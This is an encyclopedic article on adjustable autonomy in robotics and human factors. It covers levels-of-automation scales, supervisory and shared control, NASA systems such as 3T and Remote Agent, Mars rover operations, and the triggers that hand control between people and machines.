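# Adjustable autonomy and the transfer of control between people and robots, from space operations to lethal weapons

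## What adjustable autonomy is

A machine has adjustable autonomy if its level of autonomy can change while it is running. That level is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the machine does without a person. The idea belongs to robotics and to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it applies to spacecraft, aircraft and weapons. When the level changes, authority to steer the machine or make some decision usually passes from one party to another, which is called a transfer of control.

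A person and a robot can share control in more ways than a switch between manual and automatic allows. For example, a Mars rover with astronauts at a base nearby might drive itself over flat, dull ground. When it reaches an interesting cliff, an astronaut takes over the camera while the rover keeps driving. Later she takes over the steering too, but when she orders a turn on a slope steep enough to tip the rover over, the software blocks the command.

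*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), described a rover much like this one. The group worked at or with two NASA centres that were building control software for a crewed mission. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return, which is too long for steering a rover from Earth on a lengthy trip. An astronaut on Mars could steer it, but crew time is scarce and most of the ground is uninteresting. It is simpler to build a rover that can call for help than one that copes with everything alone, which would need a great deal of design work and computing power for situations it would hardly ever meet.

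Under their definition, a system's autonomy can change "to one of many levels while the system operates", and a human user, another system or the system itself can make the change. Ordinarily, a designer instead fixes the level in advance or lets the user choose only between manual and automatic.

Dorais and colleagues were also frank that "level of autonomy" can mean several things, and they listed four:

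- How complex the commands are. "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" demands more of a rover than "go straight 10 metres".
- How many subsystems the machine controls. A rover that runs both its wheels and its science instruments is more autonomous than one that runs only the wheels.
- When the machine may override a person, as the rover does on the slope.
- How long it runs alone. A year takes more than a day.

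A machine can rank high on one of these four and low on another. A household thermostat runs for years without attention but follows a very simple command. A crude tilt switch that cuts power to the wheels overrides the driver, though it has almost no intelligence. Calling a machine "highly autonomous" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which of the four they mean. The third differs from the others because it concerns who prevails in a disagreement, which has little to do with how capable the machine is.

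### The ten-level scale and its limits

The best-known numerical scale of autonomy predates the Mars work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. Its levels run from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter the view, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not. Most later work uses roughly the following version.

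| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
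| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for transfers of control. The computer may run the same program and recommend the same action at both levels, but if the person doesn't reply, it carries out the action at level 6 and not at level 5.

The levels do not all measure the same thing, though. Levels 2 to 4 concern how much advice the computer gives, 5 and 6 concern who makes the final decision, and 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. The number of levels also varies. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), a short article for air traffic controllers and pilots, lists nine, leaving out the one at which the computer judges whether the person should know. The numbers only put arrangements in a rough order, so level 6 is not twice level 3 in any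 useful sense.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea of levels of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their model splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level.

The rover example shows why that helps. Suppose the rover is looking for layered rock to drill, and engineers rate each stage from 1 to 10. The two rows show the same rover with different settings, and the ratings are invented.

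| Setting | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astronaut picks the rock | 9 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Rover picks the rock | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

With the first setting, the rover photographs every outcrop on its own, sorts the pictures with some help and then waits for the astronaut to choose a rock, which the arm drills. With the second, the astronaut aims the camera and does most of the sorting, then the software picks a rock and drills it without waiting for approval. Both settings average 6, which on the ladder means that a person has a limited time to veto, but neither includes a veto. The average also doesn't show who chose the rock, which is what an onlooker would most want to know. Likewise, a weapon that finds and sorts targets by itself but fires only on an order could get the same average as one that a person aims at an area and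 that then picks its own target.

Four numbers may still be too few to describe the rover, because it drives, takes pictures and guards against tipping, and each of those jobs has its own stages. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) draws on Miller and Parasuraman's argument that people work through hierarchies of subtasks, and that designers have to decide separately how to automate each one. The paper concludes that one adaptive system may therefore sit at several points on the scale at once, and that some systems may not fit on it anywhere.

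Researchers also disagree about whether levels help anyone design a machine. Feigh and colleagues report experiments by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation affected performance more than any other factor, but the best level depended on the operator's role and on what the experimenters measured. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubting that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces and calling the model's predictive value questionable. Sheridan defends the scale by saying that the 1978 report never offered it as a design guide. That seems right, and the levels can still be used more modestly to describe what a machine does at a given moment, provided the speaker also specifies the task and the stage.

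### Kinds of control

Engineers also sort arrangements by how the work passes between person and machine.

In teleoperation, a person controls each movement of a distant machine. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and watches while the machine closes the control loop itself by repeatedly sensing, comparing what it finds with the goal, and correcting its actions. The Mars base that Dorais and colleagues imagined uses both. Rovers collect soil samples on their own while a crew member watches. When a sample is worth a closer look, the crew member takes over and controls the cameras and robot arm directly.

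In traded control, a person and a machine take turns, with the computer either replacing the person or serving as a backup in case the person fails. At the same imagined base, astronauts lift trays of wheat onto a robot, which carries them to the harvesting area and returns with seedlings for the astronauts to put in place. In shared control, both act on one task at once, as when the astronaut steers and the software monitors the tilt. The computer can then lighten the person's work or extend what the person can do.

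Whether control is traded or shared depends on how the task is defined. When the astronaut takes over the camera and leaves the driving to the rover, she has traded control of the camera, but she and the rover share control of the expedition. Published descriptions are not always consistent about this, so it is safer to name the subtask.

Systems also differ in who may change the level of autonomy. The person changes it in an adaptable system, while an adaptive system changes it automatically based on measurements such as altitude, traffic or an estimate of how busy the operator is. Feigh and colleagues mention an adaptive design by Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft for classifying targets, which switches between automatic and manual modes when it has difficulty identifying one. The machine handles the routine cases, which gives the operator time for the hard ones. In a mixed-initiative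 system, either the person or the machine may start a transfer of control. The definition from the Mars work covers all three kinds of system.

The adaptive kind has been written about more enthusiastically but adopted more slowly. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that aviation used very little of it and that pilots and controllers still set the mode themselves in essentially every case. He saw the appeal of automation that takes over when a person has too much to do, but it would require measuring workload quickly and reliably and deciding how long the automation should wait before taking control. He was not sure that designers could define such situations well enough.

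### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons mostly use three broader categories. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person approves, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if the person has no practical chance to intervene. For the decision to act, these categories match the ten levels fairly well. The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and generally out of the loop at levels 8 to 10.

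At level 7, the machine acts and then reports, so a person's control depends on whether the action can still be undone. A person can halt the rover after learning that it has set off in a poor direction, but may not be able to stop a missile that has already left its launcher.

Sheridan objects to treating "in the loop" as a yes-or-no matter, and regards the old dispute over it among pilots and controllers as a dispute over which level of automation to use. The phrase also has two meanings. In policy it describes what the system permits a person to do, while in human factors it describes whether the person is following events. A person can have every formal power and still follow very little of what is happening.

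Sheridan's example is the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that began a climb when he wanted to descend. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft sank and slowed, an attempt to abort the landing at 100 feet failed, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage struck the sea wall. The crew were in the loop throughout by the policy definition, even though they did not know that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling airspeed.

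### Task, authority and responsibility

A transfer of control can involve who does a task, who has authority over it and who answers for the result, and it may change only one of these. Feigh and colleagues use "assignment" for who does the task. They describe authority as the power to change how the work proceeds, including the power to reassign it, and responsibility as accountability for the outcome.

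The astronaut's task on the slope is to steer. The software has authority only over commands that would tip the rover. Somebody at the base or on Earth will have to explain what happened if the rover is lost. If a faulty tilt sensor leads the software to block the one turn that would have kept the rover from sliding into a crater, the astronaut may have to answer for an outcome she had no power to prevent. Feigh and colleagues, following David Woods, call this an authority–responsibility double bind.

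Authority can also shift without changing who does the task. Under what aviation researchers call management by permission, the automation does a job once a person consents. Under management by exception, it does the same job unless a person objects. This is again the step from level 5 to level 6. Handing over a task while keeping the responsibility creates new work for the person, who now has to monitor, communicate and coordinate.

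Responsibility is the hardest of the three to hand to a machine. Feigh and colleagues speak of giving automation more of it, which makes sense if it means relying on the machine to produce a result. It makes much less sense if it means answering for the result, since nobody can call a rover to account. That responsibility falls to the people who designed, maintained or used the machine, and it is often unclear which of them should bear it. Sheridan notes that hardware faults are usually detectable, but more often the software met a situation slightly outside its design, or people slightly misunderstood what it was doing. He wanted developers to have explicit rules allocating both authority and responsibility. The same concern underlies the demand for meaningful human control of weapons, a proposed standard that people must keep enough understanding, time and power over the use of force to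 be answerable for it.

### The parts of a transfer

Any transfer of control from a machine to a person can be divided into four parts. Suppose the rover is driving itself and its wheels begin to slip in sand.

The slip is the trigger, meaning the event, measurement or request that causes a change of level. Triggers also determine how long a change lasts and when it ends. Researchers have given duration and ending less attention, according to Feigh and colleagues, although unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

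The software then needs a rule for deciding whether to wake an astronaut over this much slip or try backing out by itself first.

If the rover calls its operator, the takeover begins. This is the period in which a person who was not in control regains awareness of the situation and starts to act. Before the operator can steer usefully, she has to find the right display, see how the rover is positioned and remember what it was doing there.

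The fallback is what the machine does if she does not answer. The rover can stop and wait until morning, which does little harm if its batteries hold. An aircraft or missile in flight cannot stop and wait.

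## How it began in remote manipulation and space operations

When people steer a machine so far away that its pictures reach them late, they stop and wait. A rover stuck in sand loses little by waiting, but the delays took up operators' time, which led engineers in the 1960s to let remote machines make some decisions of their own.

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces the first modern remote arms to Argonne National Laboratory around 1945, where Goertz developed mechanical linkages that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television then allowed the operator to work from any distance. For work on the Moon, though, distance causes a delay of five or six seconds between sending a command and seeing its effect, if the signals travel by relay satellite.

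### Moving and waiting

Suppose an operator is guiding a remote gripper towards a block and sees everything three seconds late. By the time she sees the gripper touch the block and stops it, it has moved for three more seconds and knocked the block over. She also sees the effect of her correction late, so she overcorrects. A delay of 0.3 seconds is enough to spoil this kind of continuous control, and some engineers had supposed that a long delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

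Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their operators grasped a small block with a gripper that moved in two directions, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, also covered more complex tasks. Most operators adopted the same habit without instruction. They made a movement without seeing its result, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait".

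The habit was so regular that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements he had made without any. In simplified form:

T = T₀ + N(d + r)

Here T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of times the operator has to stop for feedback, d is the delay and r is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four stops would take about 23 seconds with a three-second delay.

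Ferrell's gripper was rudimentary, so his result might not have held for a more capable arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an Argonne arm that followed the operator's own arm and hand in all six directions of movement and rotation. He produced the delay by running one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape, which at 7.5 inches a second delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg in a total of 360 trials, half of them with the delay.

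All three students adopted move-and-wait unprompted, and completion time again rose in line with the number of waits. The delay did the most harm during final positioning, which needed the most precision and therefore the most stops. Black also noticed problems that the formula leaves out. Holding an arm still for 3.5 seconds is hard, and breathing alone could make the gripper drift. Because the operators had no sense of touch, they sometimes pressed the gripper against the table without realising it, and might go through several rounds of moving and waiting before they worked out why it would not move.

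Sheridan explains that restoring the operator's sense of touch can make the arm unstable, because if the controls push back on the hand several seconds late, the push disturbs whatever the hand is doing by then.

Move-and-wait is good enough for driving on the Moon, where Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rover by teleoperation in 1970. But the extra time grows with the delay. With the 40-minute round-trip signal delay to Mars, the four stops that added 13 seconds in the example above would add two hours and forty minutes.

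### From steering to supervising

The formula suggests two remedies: shortening the delay or having the operator stop less often. If the delay is fixed, the operator can stop less often by letting the machine handle the parts of the task that need quick feedback. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed this for work on the Moon and beyond. A computer at the remote site would make limited decisions on its own while a person supervised it from Earth.

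McCandlish, a student of Sheridan's, had already tried a small version in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1966). The experiment used a PDP-1, an early computer, to display a pair of fingers, a block and ground with two holes. The operator had to pick up the block and place it in a hole. He could steer the fingers with two knobs, or flip a switch to call one of three routines, which simulated a controller at the remote site. One grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the narrow hole, and the third set it down and let go. The routines relied on simulated sensors for touch, load and speed, so they didn't have to wait for signals from the operator.

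Control already passed in both directions in this system. While a routine was running, the computer ignored the operator's steering, but he could switch the routine off at any time, and he regained control when it finished. McCandlish also described a more ambitious machine that would request further instructions if it could not carry out an order, much like NASA's rover that calls for help.

His results only modestly favoured supervision, which seemed to have some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. His subjects were three friends working on a very simple simulated task. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* found that trading control with a computer shortened completion times and that people preferred it to manual control, but this was also a preliminary evaluation.

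McCandlish also saw a drawback. A supervisor needs a language for giving orders, and the richer that language is, the more work it takes to express an intention in the exact form the machine requires. Mars rover teams still spend much of their day translating their intentions into commands.

*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993), a review of thirty years of such research, describes a range of options for supervisory control. The simplest arm only changes how it regulates its own movement once it touches something, while more capable ones run larger parts of the task themselves. Supervisory control can help even without a delay, because a machine that senses a slipping object can tighten its grip sooner than a distant person can react. Direct control under delay can also be made easier, for example by drawing a stick figure of the arm over the delayed picture to predict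 where the arm will be. Sheridan reports that this saved operators several rounds of moving and waiting.

In the same year, a German experiment called ROTEX tried several of these methods in orbit. It used a small robot arm with range, touch and force sensors in its gripper, installed in a laboratory aboard the Space Shuttle *Columbia*. Astronauts operated the arm on board, and people on the ground operated it across a delay of around six seconds, using a predictive display. The ground team also used "tele-sensor programming", in which they rehearsed a movement in simulation, along with the sensor readings it should produce, and the real arm then used its actual readings to correct the movement. In one test, computers on the ground tracked a free-floating object, predicted its motion far enough ahead to allow for the delay, and guided the arm to catch it.

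Routine operations changed much more slowly. Nine years later, in *Advances in Robotic, Human, and Autonomous Systems for Missions of Space Exploration*, Gross, Briggs and colleagues summarised a NASA survey reporting that people still carefully teleoperated the large arms on the Shuttle and the space station. A free-flying inspection camera that NASA tried in 1997 had no autonomy.

### What a Mars crew could not spare

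To support their argument that crew time was scarce, Dorais and colleagues cited a plan for eight astronauts to spend 600 days on the surface, with seven hours a day each for productive work. The plan allowed one hour for monitoring, inspecting, calibrating, maintaining and repairing everything that kept them alive.

That hour looks optimistic. In a closed-chamber test at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1997, four people each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone. Engineers supported them around the clock, and the chamber contained only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would need. Dorais and colleagues also expected a real crew to have four to six people, which would leave more maintenance for each person.

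In Earth orbit, ground staff do most of this work. Korsmeyer, Clancy and colleagues report in *Crew-Centered Operations* that ground teams generated about 500,000 commands a year on average for the Shuttle and the station. They first call these large teams a major cost, but later estimate, from anecdotal experience, that flight controllers account for less than 1% of programme budgets. If that estimate is right, replacing controllers with software would save little money. The better argument for software is that controllers on Earth are too far away to help a Mars crew in an emergency.

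Dorais and colleagues also argued that a rover able to call for help is simpler to build. This was an engineering judgement, as they did not build both kinds of rover and compare them. Even if they are right, the designer has to make sure that the rover can recognise rare cases and that a person is available to deal with them.

### 3T and the closed chamber

NASA had two control systems meant to work this way. Johnson Space Center and the contractor TRACLabs/Metrica developed one of them, 3T, which is named for its three tiers of software.

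The bottom tier consists of skills, small programs that read sensors and act on the hardware in a continuous loop. A skill might add acid or base to a tank to keep its acidity steady. The middle tier is a sequencer, which switches skills on and off, sets their targets and checks whether they are having the intended effect. The top tier is a planner, which works out which jobs to do and when, given the goals and the available time and supplies.

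Suppose the planner schedules a planting, which requires a warm chamber. The sequencer breaks the task into steps and activates a skill that runs a heater, along with a monitor that tracks the temperature. If the temperature doesn't rise, the sequencer turns on a second heater. If that fails too, the sequencer can put the equipment in a safe state, and the planner can look for another plan, such as planting on a different day.

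All this depends on a principle the designers called cognizant failure. Every control law, the rule by which a skill turns readings into actions, works only within a certain range of conditions and can become unstable outside it. The skill therefore has to detect when conditions have left that range and report this to the tier above. Otherwise, neither the sequencer nor a person would have a reason to step in.

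A person can also take the place of any tier. An engineer can set the strategy instead of the planner, or choose the sequence of actions while the skills execute it.

In the 1997 chamber test, four people lived sealed in for 91 days. Plants in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide from the crew's breath and a waste incinerator into oxygen. 3T moved the gases between the chambers, running day and night for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support controls. With 3T, gas transfer took six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each harvest, or roughly 18 to 20 hours a week in total. The two totals may not cover quite the same duties, but the saving was clearly large.

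The engineers could still step in, for example by switching off the automatic handling of oxygen, rerouting the gas by hand and then switching the automation back on. These manual commands went through the 3T software, which kept a record of the valves' positions and did not overwrite them. The software could also query people, and it requested laboratory results when it had no sensor for something.

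Routing manual work through the software dealt with part of the problem of how a machine takes back control from a person. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues point out in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that the software can't always tell what the person has done. She may have forgotten to turn a valve, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one the robot expects. The machine then resumes work with incorrect information about its surroundings and no warning of the error.

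The best evidence on how people came to rely on such a system is their account of a later 3T project, a water-recovery plant at Johnson with about 200 sensors and actuators. The software ran unattended for 98.75% of a 6,768-hour test. At first the engineers insisted that somebody stay overnight, and they became willing to leave it alone only after three months.

They also found faults that only long use would have exposed. When engineers flushed some of the tubes by hand, the pressure fell and set off an automatic shutdown. The 3T team added a button that suspended the shutdown for twenty minutes and then restored it, so nobody had to remember to turn it back on. Network errors were more damaging. Several times they cut the skills off from the sequencer, and the pumps kept running at their last settings. One pump emptied a tank and drew air at high pressure into the filter membranes, which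 ruined them. The team then gave each skill a timer that would put its equipment in a protected state after about five minutes without contact.

### Remote Agent and Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was for spacecraft with nobody on board. It had four parts:

- A mission manager held the goals for the whole flight, broke them into periods of a couple of weeks, and kept back fuel and other supplies for later periods.
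- A planner turned the goals for each period into a schedule, with some freedom about when each task started and finished.
- An executive carried out the schedule and coordinated the hardware.
- A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had gone wrong and how to get round it.

For example, a valve may not respond when the executive tries to close it. The executive then queries the diagnosis program for a way to close the valve without disturbing anything else. The program may recommend resetting a circuit breaker or closing another valve further along the same pipe. If no repair works, the planner makes a new schedule that doesn't use the valve.

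In one simulation, a spacecraft needed to brake into orbit around Saturn, but its main engine overheated. The spacecraft would have flown past the planet before advice could arrive from Earth, so its software needed enough autonomy to manage alone. The software shut the engine down, started a backup it had prepared in advance, made a new plan, and coped with a failed gyroscope during the burn.

NASA flew Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a low-cost probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Ground controllers could share control with the software in four ways. They could send a conventional list of timed commands and run everything themselves. They could send commands with conditions attached and leave the software to recover from faults. They could let it carry out its own plan while they sent occasional commands, or they could leave it entirely alone.

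Remote Agent was originally meant to control the spacecraft for the whole mission. By the time it flew, according to Freed and colleagues, it had only partial control, for two weeks when nothing critical was due to happen.

The experiment began on 17 May 1999. The next day, the ion engine kept running after Remote Agent's plan called for it to stop. The executive had deadlocked, with parts of the program each waiting for another to act first. One process had checked for a change, found none, and gone to sleep until it received a signal. The signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so the process missed it and never woke. Controllers ended the run and took back control of the spacecraft. They tried again on 21 May with a six-hour scenario, and over the two runs Remote Agent met all its test objectives, including recovery from simulated faults such as a thruster stuck shut.

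The experiment succeeded, but the fault matters for anyone relying on a machine to call for help. Remote Agent could diagnose a stuck valve because it had a model of the spacecraft's hardware, but it had no such model of its own executive. When the executive froze, it was people on the ground who noticed that the engine was still running. They had time to act because managers had scheduled the test for a quiet part of the flight.

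Ordinary testing is poor at finding this kind of error, because it may appear only when two events happen in a particular order. Before the flight, researchers had used model checking on another part of the executive. This method examines every possible order of events in a model of a program, and it found several timing errors that testing had missed. A later study concluded that, with more automated tools, model checking would very likely have caught the error that occurred in flight.

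### Who drives a Mars rover

No crew has reached Mars, so no astronaut is nearby to help its rovers, and they communicate with Earth only at intervals. Gross and colleagues put the practical delay for robotic missions at about a day, mostly because data had to wait for a relay satellite to pass overhead. Rover teams still move and wait, but they send a day's worth of commands for each move.

*Perseverance*, which landed in 2021, does most of its own driving within those moves. It photographs the ground, maps the obstacles and chooses a path around them. Verma and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that the rover's self-driving system had assessed the route for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance assessed autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which the rover *Opportunity* reached over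 14 years.

People decide nearly everything else about the day. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten of the staff who run *Perseverance* and the older rover *Curiosity*. The scientists set goals for the next two or three months and use them to outline the next three to five Martian days. The detailed plan usually covers a single day. Scientists propose observations, engineers run simulations to see how many the rover has the power and time for, and the two groups negotiate until they agree. Engineers then translate the plan into commands and send them to the rover, which normally departs very little from the plan.

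Judged by the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, *Perseverance* is therefore highly autonomous in carrying out a drive but much less so in deciding where to go. The 88% figure for self-driving does not measure its autonomy in choosing destinations.

The interviews also suggest that the planning has been hard to hand over because much of what the scientists want never appears in the commands. Some staff spend their days explaining to engineers why an observation matters, spotting requests that conflict, and judging what a colleague would accept instead. Managers created several of these jobs months after the missions began, when the need became obvious. A rover that planned its own day would have to know when a scientist would gladly give up one photograph for another, which people now work out by talking to each other.

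Shortening the delay may not change these habits quickly. In 2002, Gross and colleagues had two geologists in California explore a crater in the Canadian Arctic through a pretend rover, a person on an all-terrain vehicle who took instructions by e-mail. With a delay of minutes, the team expected the geologists to explore much as they would on foot, but more slowly. Instead, the geologists drew up rigid plans, much as a rover team would, partly because they lost track of where they were whenever the vehicle moved.

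### Why space engineers hold autonomy back

NASA has had capable autonomous software since the 1990s but has been slow to fly it. One well-known example, an experiment on the satellite Earth Observing-1, ran only after the satellite had finished its main mission. Freed and colleagues find the managers' caution easy to understand. Such software makes decisions that are hard to inspect, and it is often a research product or written for a single mission, so that mission is its first real use. An airliner's automation goes through long flight tests, and its pilots can usually take over or land if it fails, but a space probe has neither safeguard.

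They propose extending autonomy in small steps. Managers might first let the software adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and only later the choice of goals. Each step makes the machine more adaptable but harder to predict.

Three of the 3T developers later built this gradual approach into NASA's written procedures. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues let a user set each step to manual, automatic or automatic with consent, in which the software requests approval before it acts and stops the procedure if the user refuses. Every adjustable step includes both a manual and an automatic method, so changing the setting does not require recertifying the procedure. They tested the approach on simulated power failures aboard the space station and found that the existing procedures often left out the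 conditions that had to hold before a step was safe. Astronauts and controllers learned those conditions in training, but someone had to write them down before a machine could take over.

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals at five companies in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and all five worked in management or leadership, but they gave reasons that a purely technical account would miss.

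Some of the obstacles were technical. Computers that can survive in space are still slow, which limits how much software a satellite can run. New kinds of robot also tend to start under close human control, because their makers need data from space before they can write the autonomous software.

Money mattered at least as much. One interviewee said of autonomy that "you're spending $100 to save a nickel", and called people the cheapest computers available. Others expected the investment to pay off over many missions, and complained that trained operators are expensive to keep on hand for rare events. The disagreement partly reflects what each company builds, since a company with a thousand satellites can spread the cost of software over far more spacecraft than the builder of a single probe.

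Several interviewees saw human intervention as a possible risk, worrying that an operator under pressure would take control and use up the fuel. One company still let people abort its spacecraft's operations, mainly so that customers and operators would trust it, although the interviewee thought that an abort at the wrong moment could make the whole operation riskier.

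## What triggers a change of control

A person can start a transfer of control by pressing an abort button. Software can also start one, but it needs a signal to trigger the transfer. Feigh and colleagues sort these triggers into five categories, based on whether they concern the operator, the machine itself (the "system"), the environment, the task or mission, or the time and place.

Each family of triggers leaves out what the others measure. For example, a wind gauge cannot detect that the pilot is exhausted.

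### From fighter cockpits to five families

The scheme has its roots in work for the US Navy. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, examined a proposal for fighter aircraft. Researchers feared that pilots who left a job to a machine for a whole flight would lose track of it, and eventually lose the skill to do it themselves. An adaptive aircraft would take the job over only while the pilot needed help. For that it had to detect the need, and the 1992 report describes four methods:

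- Critical events. Designers list events in advance and attach a change to each. The start of a "pop-up" attack, for example, might make all of the aircraft's defensive measures automatic.
- Measured workload. The aircraft estimates from moment to moment how hard the pilot is working, often from how well the pilot performs.
- Bodily signals, such as brain activity, heart rate or the size of the pupils.
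- Models of the pilot, which predict from the tasks at hand when the pilot will need help.

Critical events are the easiest triggers to program, and commanders can match them to their tactics. But somebody has to foresee each event, and each one causes the same change whether the pilot is overloaded or idle. Measuring the pilot avoids that problem if the instruments are good enough. A model needs no instruments, but it is only as good as the theory behind it, and an enemy will try to do things the model doesn't account for.

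Because these methods have different weaknesses, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested combining them. For instance, an incoming missile might make the automatic defences available, while a workload measure determined whether they turned on. They did not claim that any of this worked, since nobody had yet reliably shown it in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. One pioneer of the idea recalled that pilots' comments in the mid-1970s ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", although by 1987 they were more positive.

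Three of the four methods concern the pilot, and all three fall into the operator family of the later scheme. The fourth method uses critical events, which are spread across the scheme's other four families.

### Environment, system, task and place

An environment trigger responds to conditions outside the machine. The controller of a large wind turbine, for example, measures wind speed and turns the blades to catch less wind when the speed exceeds a safe limit. Such a trigger fails if the sensor is faulty or the danger comes from something the sensor does not measure.

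Poor light could be a trigger for robots that rely on cameras. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared control modes for a two-armed robot that works on building façades. With good calibration and a clear view, the robot drilled most successfully on its own. In very poor light, or with 50 to 75% of the view blocked, a semi-automatic mode succeeded more often, because the operator could make sense of the scene and correct the arm. The experiment did not test an automatic switch between modes, so it does not show how dark it should get before the robot hands over control.

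Terrain difficulty is harder to reduce to one number. An operator may needlessly override a ground robot because a slope looks too risky, even though the robot can climb it. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) proposes a measure that combines what the robot can physically cross, how the operator sees the ground, and how much risk the operator accepts. Software could use this measure to adjust how much of the driving the robot does.

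System triggers come from the state of the machine, such as its speed, its mode, a fault or a lost radio link. Many luxury cars adjust steering sensitivity according to speed. For robots that have learned their movements from data, the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists three common reasons for a person to step in: an unfamiliar situation, low confidence in the next movement, and a physical limit. The weakness of system triggers is that the machine has to detect its own problems. Remote Agent sent no alarm when its executive froze, and a learned program can have high confidence in a bad movement.

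Task triggers depend on the stage of the work. Airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing so that the pilots can concentrate. It is hard to tell which task a person is doing without constantly asking. Most software infers the task from the controls the person uses, and the inference can be wrong.

*Assistron* (2026) describes a robot arm that reaches towards objects by itself but is too imprecise to grasp them well. When the software predicts a grasp or a release, it gives control to a user with a joystick and takes it back afterwards. Closeness to an object was a poor trigger because the arm often passes near things it won't touch, so the designers combined the predicted probability of contact with a predicted opening or closing of the gripper.

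The simplest triggers are time and place. An airliner's software might change mode ten miles before the descent begins, and air-defence systems on warships use the range of an approaching aircraft. Clocks and position sensors are usually reliable, but they don't measure whether the change is wanted, so a timer could return a task to a pilot in the middle of an emergency.

Location works better as a trigger when something about the location requires a person's input. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a team of different kinds of robots explores mostly on its own. At certain points of interest, a robot suspends its mission and waits for the operator to indicate where to take a measurement or how to position its arm.

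### The operator's own request

The original trigger, and still a common one, is a person pressing a button. That person may have noticed something the machine has no sensor to detect. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares several ways of teaching robots through human corrections, and in most of them a person watching the robot decides when to take over.

A button can also work as well as a more elaborate way of transferring control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) tested a telepresence robot, which carries a camera and screen so that a distant user can move around a building. Outcomes were similar for users who pressed a button to switch between automatic and manual driving and for those who shared control, nudging the robot's path while it kept driving.

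But the people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey of how people control large groups of robots, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) warn that overloaded operators may delegate tasks too late.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this drawback in two experiments with students, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. The students did several jobs at once, much as a pilot does. They kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks and watched gauges for failures. The computer could take over only the joystick task.

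In the first experiment, the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, triggered the switches. In the second, participants pressed the space bar to get ten seconds of automation. Each experiment also had a comparison group whose members received the same pattern of switches as someone else, whatever they did themselves.

Those with the space bar rated their workload at 73.5 on average, against 58.6 for those with the EEG trigger. They also seemed reluctant to press it. Most had the automation on for only about 7% of the time, though a few reached 40%. They reported more workload than the comparison group who received their switches without choosing them (60.5), and they balanced the fuel less well, apparently because they also had to decide when to ask for help.

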